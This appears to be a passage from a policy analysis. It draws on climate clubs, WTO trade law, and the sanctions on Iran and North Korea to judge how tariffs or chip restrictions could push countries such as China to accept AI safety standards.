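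| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff does not bring everyone in; at 9%, membership keeps changing and averages about four regions |

At moderate tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions prefer to pay the tariff.

### Why an ambitious club fails

The club fails at high carbon prices because the penalty for staying out doesn't grow with the emissions cut required of members. A 4% tariff costs an outsider the same whether that cut is small or large, while the cost of making the cut rises much faster than its size.

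The American example shows how quickly this happens. Nordhaus always sets the carbon price equal to the damage from a ton of emissions. Doubling the price roughly doubles both the size of the cut and the cost of the last ton, so the benefit of free riding rises about fourfold. Without the tariff, staying out was worth $8.2 billion more than joining at a price of $25 a ton, so it would be worth about $33 billion more at $50 and $131 billion more at $100. The tariff still shifts the comparison in favor of joining by about $52 billion, so the United States would join at $50 and stay out at $100. This rough calculation keeps the other members fixed but matches the pattern in the full model.

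A required test of AI models for biological risks is like a low carbon price, and a modest penalty might persuade most countries to adopt it. A limit on the speed of AI progress is more like a $100 carbon price, particularly for a government that thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world. If a coalition asks for much more than the test without raising the penalty or offering better terms, it may achieve less safety than if it had asked for the test alone.

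A climate club can use a single number that everyone can compare. AI has no measure as simple. The closest is the number of operations used in training, but its meaning changes as training methods improve. A club that uses tariffs, however, needs large markets rather than control of scarce inputs, and the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan have large markets even without American chips. Cheap Chinese hardware would not let an exporter avoid their tariffs, though it would help one that sold mainly to China.

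The tariff in the model also costs members less than a chip ban would. A small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, partly by making foreign sellers lower their prices, while refusing to sell chips loses the seller money. This should make a tariff more credible, but only if the other side does not retaliate, and Nordhaus assumes that it doesn't. China answered American export controls with controls on rare earths, so the model's result that China joins in 63% of cases with tariffs is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real one.

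China also wants a weaker climate club than most members do. In the model, with damage of $25 a ton and a 5% tariff, China's preferred carbon price is $14, compared with $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. If the members that want the highest price set the standard, the club may lose China, the country it most needs.

Nordhaus rules out side payments, except for easier treatment of very poor countries. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any division can be undone by a new deal of this kind. The ozone fund made payments without this trouble, perhaps because it covered compliance costs rather than dividing up the gains. An AI coalition that negotiated a separate package of chips and cash with each recruit would be more exposed to such bargaining.

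The model also leaves out sudden catastrophes. Nordhaus notes that a threshold beyond which damage became unlimited would change the results, since many combinations of countries could do just enough to stay below it. AI may be closer to that case than climate change is. A government might give up a great deal to avoid a disaster, but it might also count on others to do enough.

### How far trade law allows a penalty

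World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require members to treat one another's goods equally, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting health and national security. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits fit fairly easily within these rules because they cover only ozone-depleting chemicals and related products, and because a country outside the protocol can avoid them by complying with its requirements. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, points to similar restrictions in the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste. No government has brought a WTO case against the protocol's trade limits.

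A tariff on everything an outsider sells would be much harder to defend. Nordhaus thinks it would conflict with existing law, so he wants governments to amend the law to permit climate tariffs and forbid retaliation. He would rather do this openly than stretch an obscure exception, and he warns against using such tariffs for every worthy cause. He also worries about damaging an open trading system that took decades to build.

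The WTO can make a threat of tariffs effective. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. He dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. But the WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing it.

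An AI coalition would be safest legally if it restricted only the models and chips covered by its standards, and exempted any outsider that met those standards. Governments could probably defend such limits as protection against a shared danger, but would find it harder to justify tariffs on Chinese cars or clothing in the name of AI safety. Amending the WTO's rules first, as Nordhaus recommends, would probably require China's agreement, because members normally decide by consensus.

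## Sanctions for nuclear agreements: Iran and North Korea

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits were narrow. To stop the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, governments tried to cut both countries' whole economies off from trade and banking. Iran accepted strict limits on its programme in 2015, three years after the heaviest sanctions began, but the agreement collapsed after the United States left it. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite deeper isolation.

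### Iran's agreement of 2015

The dispute with Iran is mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the few percent needed for power stations or the about 90% needed for bombs. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb.

In 2012 the United States began to threaten foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil. American diplomats also pressed China, India, Turkey, Japan and South Korea to buy less, according to testimony to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Oil had provided about 80% of the Iranian government's foreign currency and two-thirds of its budget.

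Iran's losses under sanctions were severe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018), oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to 1.1 million, and more than $120 billion in Iranian reserves was stuck abroad. The report also puts the economy's contraction at 9% a year from 2012 to 2015, which looks too high, since four such years would shrink it by nearly a third. Other official figures show a 9% fall over the two years to March 2014. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, estimated in 2015 that the economy was about 20% smaller than it would have been without sanctions. His estimate is compatible with the 9% fall over two years because it also counts the growth Iran would otherwise have had.

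Under the 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, dismantle two-thirds of its centrifuges and ship 97% of its enriched uranium abroad, according to No Labels' *What Was the 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal*. It also agreed to enrich only at Natanz and to limit its research on better centrifuges, as Brookings' *The Grand Bargain* explains. In return, Iran got relief from nuclear sanctions and was allowed to keep enriching. Allowing enrichment was a large concession by the United States, which had opposed the spread of national enrichment plants for decades.

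How much sanctions contributed to the deal is still in dispute. Trita Parsi, who campaigned for the deal, argues in *Losing an Enemy* (2017) that they had little effect on Iran's position and that the breakthrough came when Washington accepted Iranian enrichment. According to an account from NIAC, the organisation Parsi founded, the time Iran would have needed to produce material for a bomb fell from 12 months in January 2012 to eight to 12 weeks a year later. President Obama concluded that Iran would have a nuclear option before sanctions could force it to yield.

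Jervis, Gallucci and colleagues (2018) reviewed Parsi's book in *Roundtable 10-7* and thought he was almost certainly wrong to suggest that sanctions had delayed the agreement. Jervis had at first thought Congress's demand for tighter sanctions was a mistake, but came to believe it was probably necessary. Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in 1994, doubts that pressure alone would have worked but thinks it mattered when combined with talks. Few people in this argument are neutral. The Washington Institute notes that Parsi took part in the campaign for the deal, and its own reviewer worked on Iran policy for President George W. Bush.

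Nobody can say exactly how much of the credit for the nuclear deal belongs to sanctions, because several things changed in 2013. Sanctions were near their peak, Washington gave way on enrichment, and Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a settlement. In terms of the joining condition, the penalty for refusing had risen and Iran had to give up less to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2020) credits sanctions with contributing to the deal but finds that they had not changed Iran's missile programme or its support for armed groups abroad.

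### From withdrawal to war

President Trump left the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and added new sanctions to the old ones. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then expanded enrichment, according to the Stimson Center's *An Acute Power Imbalance Helped Doom the Iran Nuclear Deal*. The United States now wanted much more than it had in 2015, including an end to all enrichment. Iran offered no further concessions and used its nuclear advances as leverage, according to an analysis republished by CBRNE Central.

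The new sanctions hurt Iran but did not stop it from selling oil. EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes* (2026) estimates that Iran's oil export revenue recovered from $15 billion in 2020 to about $41 billion in 2025. Some of the recovery came from higher oil prices after the pandemic, but Iran had also found buyers, mainly in China, at a discount of only $2 to $4 a barrel.

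The two campaigns are useful to compare because both targeted Iran. In 2012 most large buyers of Iranian oil took part, and the demand eventually became one that Iran could accept. After 2018 the United States acted largely alone and asked for more, and it had just reimposed sanctions it had agreed to lift. Any of these differences could explain why the second campaign failed, and together they made success very unlikely.

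By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the United States bombed three of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended them in November, according to the agency's report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

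A second war began on February 28, 2026. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports after talks failed in April. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a memorandum drafted in June, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two governments were to negotiate a final settlement within 60 days and discuss a $300 billion reconstruction fund, according to Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026). The arrangement failed, and the blockade resumed after about a month.

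The talks were still deadlocked in early December. In November the secretary of Iran's security council repeated that its enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* outlines Iran's latest offer to reopen the strait within 48 hours once the United States lifts the blockade and sanctions. Uranium is not among the reported terms. Iran is now using the strait as leverage, which was not part of the 2015 deal.

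Inspectors still cannot verify where Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Sanctions alone did not cause this, since Iran shut the inspectors out after the bombing. But the collapse of the 2015 agreement had already removed the limits that kept the stockpile small.

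### When signing does not end the penalty

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States has repeatedly given governments reason to doubt that complying will end their sanctions. Iraq dismantled its most dangerous weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

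The joining condition can include this doubt. Let r be the chance that the coalition imposes the penalty even after a state has joined. The state now joins if

B − C − r × P > V − p × P

The invented state from earlier faces an 80% chance of a penalty of 50 if it refuses to join. If it fully trusts the coalition not to punish it after joining, joining yields 10 and staying out yields 0. A 20% chance of being punished anyway removes that advantage. At 30%, joining yields −5, so the state stays out. A larger penalty could still persuade it to join, but only because punishment remains more likely if it refuses than if it complies.

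Miller suggests giving Congress an early chance to vote down a deal, so that members are less likely to undermine it later. He would speed up the benefits with export credits, and sometimes lift sanctions imposed for other reasons. The last suggestion would be the hardest to apply to an AI agreement with China, because Washington justifies its chip controls mainly on military grounds.

### North Korea and its largest trading partner

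North Korea also made a deal, the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which it froze its plutonium production for eight years in exchange for promised benefits, including eased sanctions. According to Miller, the United States repeatedly delayed those benefits, and North Korea then started a secret uranium programme. The United States abandoned the framework, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006. When Gallucci reviewed Parsi's book, he thought North Korea had enough material for ten to twenty weapons.

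Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) observe in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* that comprehensive US sanctions had already ended almost all commercial ties with North Korea, so the United States had little trade left to cut. Most of the remaining pressure had to come from China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner. Gallucci reports that most analysts think China limited or undercut the sanctions. China dislikes the nuclear programme, but if North Korea collapsed, refugees could cross into China and American forces could move closer to its border.

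China voted for much harsher United Nations sanctions in 2016 and 2017, including bans on North Korea's coal, textiles and seafood. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted most of these sanctions. President Trump thought that was too little and refused. The sanctions had therefore made Kim willing to negotiate a partial limit, but not to disarm. In 2020, North Korea closed its border to keep out the coronavirus and lost most of its remaining trade with China, but its weapons programme continued.

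North Korea's government is very hard to coerce. Its leaders do not face competitive elections, can make ordinary people bear the hardship, and regard nuclear weapons as protection against being overthrown. Better Chinese enforcement of sanctions might have won tighter limits, but the government survived the loss of trade when the border closed, so it is doubtful that trade pressure alone would have ended the programme.

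### Why one count finds 34% and another 4%

Hufbauer and colleagues assembled 174 cases of sanctions from 1914 to 2000, which they divided into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an observation as a success if the two scores multiplied to at least 9, and 70 observations (34%) were successes. This standard is generous, since a partly achieved goal and a modest contribution are enough to meet it.

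Success depended on the size of the demand and on how the two countries got on beforehand.

| Earlier relations | Modest policy change | Other major policy change | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordial | 50% | 56% | 46% |
| Neutral | 68% | 29% | 33% |
| Antagonistic | 13% | 0% | 19% |

Some cells contain few cases, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between adversaries and other targets. Sanctions succeeded against an adversary in nine observations, seven of which also involved military force or the threat of it.

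In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that Hufbauer and his co-authors had claimed among 115 cases in an earlier edition. He credited sanctions only if the target made a significant concession after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation was more convincing.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, a military threat or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome | 18 |
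| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was an ordinary trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence was unclear | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

That leaves a success rate of about 4%. The two methods classify Rhodesia differently. Hufbauer's team counted the end of white minority rule in 1979 as a success for sanctions, while Pape attributed it to the guerrilla war, because the government had coped with sanctions for ten years before the military threat grew.

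In their counts, Pape asks whether sanctions can win political concessions without force, while Hufbauer's team asks whether they contribute to such concessions. Even Iran's 2015 agreement might fail Pape's test, since Iran also faced threats of air strikes. His test is more relevant to a coalition that doesn't intend to threaten war over AI. But it is severe, because sanctions get no credit for helping when a military threat decides the outcome.

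Both counts probably understate how effective threats can be because, as Drezner argued, early concessions are less well documented than long, public failures such as the sanctions on Cuba.

### The bombs that nobody started

In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of American sanctions credible by passing laws to penalise countries that sought nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that from then on the threat deterred states from starting weapons programmes, but that sanctions did not stop programmes already under way. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

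A hypothetical example shows how counting only imposed sanctions can understate the policy's effect. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because it threatens sanctions. The other five are less dependent and go ahead, and sanctions later stop one of them. A study of imposed sanctions would find a 20% success rate, although the policy had restrained 16 of the 20 governments.

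Miller measures dependence by security as well as trade, so his result does not isolate the effect of economic pressure. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, so they had much more to lose than exports. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* counts the pressure on American allies over nuclear weapons in the 1970s as a success, which fits Drezner's view that allies concede more readily than adversaries. Hufbauer's team also counted the 1976 pressure on Taiwan as a success, but Pape disagrees because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Further American pressure ended the programme in 1988.

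Other scholars have largely accepted Miller's broader case. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* on his later book, Julia MacDonald calls his emphasis on sanctions convincing. It is still hard to know how many of the deterred governments would have built a bomb without the threat of sanctions.

### China is not Miller's deterred state

China resembles the states that Miller finds hard to stop with sanctions. Its AI programme is well under way, it doesn't rely on American protection, and it can retaliate, as it did by restricting rare earth exports. Its economy is also unusually large for a sanctions target. In the median case studied by Hufbauer and colleagues, the country imposing sanctions had an economy about 105 times the size of the target's, while the American economy is only about one and a half times the size of China's. They found that relative size made little difference to whether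 sanctions succeeded, but so few of their cases involved economies of similar size that the finding may not apply to China.

Their figures on economic cost support the same conclusion. Excluding Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national product, compared with 1.6% for failed ones. For China, 3.3% would be about $650 billion a year, more than the value of all the goods it sells to the United States. A modest demand might need much less pressure, since 3.3% is an average and not a threshold. But imposing a large loss would require many allies to take part, and their economies would suffer too.

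Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength immediately instead of tightening them slowly. If Washington carried out the kind of trade threat Goldstein and Salib propose by starting with small cuts and increasing them in steps, China would have time to adapt. But full-strength sanctions would make retaliation more damaging and leave less room for negotiation. A narrower demand would avoid much of this dilemma. If China and the United States had neutral relations, a request to test models for biological risks would fall into the category with the highest success rate in Hufbauer and colleagues' table, while a limit on AI progress would count as a major policy change. If the two countries count as antagonists, even modest requests have a poor record.

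Smaller states that need foreign chips are much closer to Miller's deterred cases. The Gulf monarchies and Malaysia have not built frontier laboratories that rival those of the United States or China, and the Gulf states depend on American military protection. A coalition would probably have most influence over such countries before they invested heavily in training frontier models. It should therefore publish its safety conditions early enough for governments to plan for them.

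Selling chips might even increase that influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek the bomb, because the programmes attract monitoring and give the country more to lose from sanctions. A country that builds its AI industry on imported chips would similarly be easier to monitor and penalize. The comparison favours conditional sales over a ban, but it is weaker for chips because a country could use the same ones for hospitals one month and to train a dangerous model the next, whereas a power reactor can contribute to a bomb only with other facilities.

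### How isolation defeats itself

Cutting a country off gives it a reason to make what it can no longer buy. Pape thinks modern states can usually reduce the damage this way. Iran and North Korea both secretly obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan and then expanded their own production. How quickly a target finds substitutes depends on what the coalition withholds. Iran could not easily replace its oil customers in 2012, just as China cannot soon replace foreign chipmaking machines.

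Isolation can also strengthen the government it is meant to weaken. Nationalism makes people more willing to endure hardship, according to Pape, and rulers can shift that hardship onto their opponents. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, admitted in December 2026 that sanctions were harmful but called them "a cost to pay for our sovereignty", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran’s FM acknowledges costly impact of US sanctions*. Hardship does not always help hardliners, though, as Rouhani's election showed. Much depends on what the sanctioning countries demand. Iranians who wanted sanctions lifted could support limits on enrichment without giving up what their government presented as a national right.

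Sanctions can also reduce contact with the target country. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2009 after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. AI sanctions could cause a similar loss without any expulsion. When a Chinese laboratory rents chips abroad, the data centre's owner knows who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. If the laboratory moves the work to a domestic data centre with Huawei chips, foreign governments lose that information. Ending visits between researchers would also remove one of the few ways to learn how Chinese companies test their models.

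A coalition that has already cut its trade with a country has little left to threaten it with, which is why the United States had to rely on China to pressure North Korea. An agreement can rebuild that leverage by restoring trade. By early 2018, Iran's oil exports had recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day, so it again had much to lose by cheating. The United States then reimposed sanctions while Iran was still complying, which left it with much less to threaten when Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year later.
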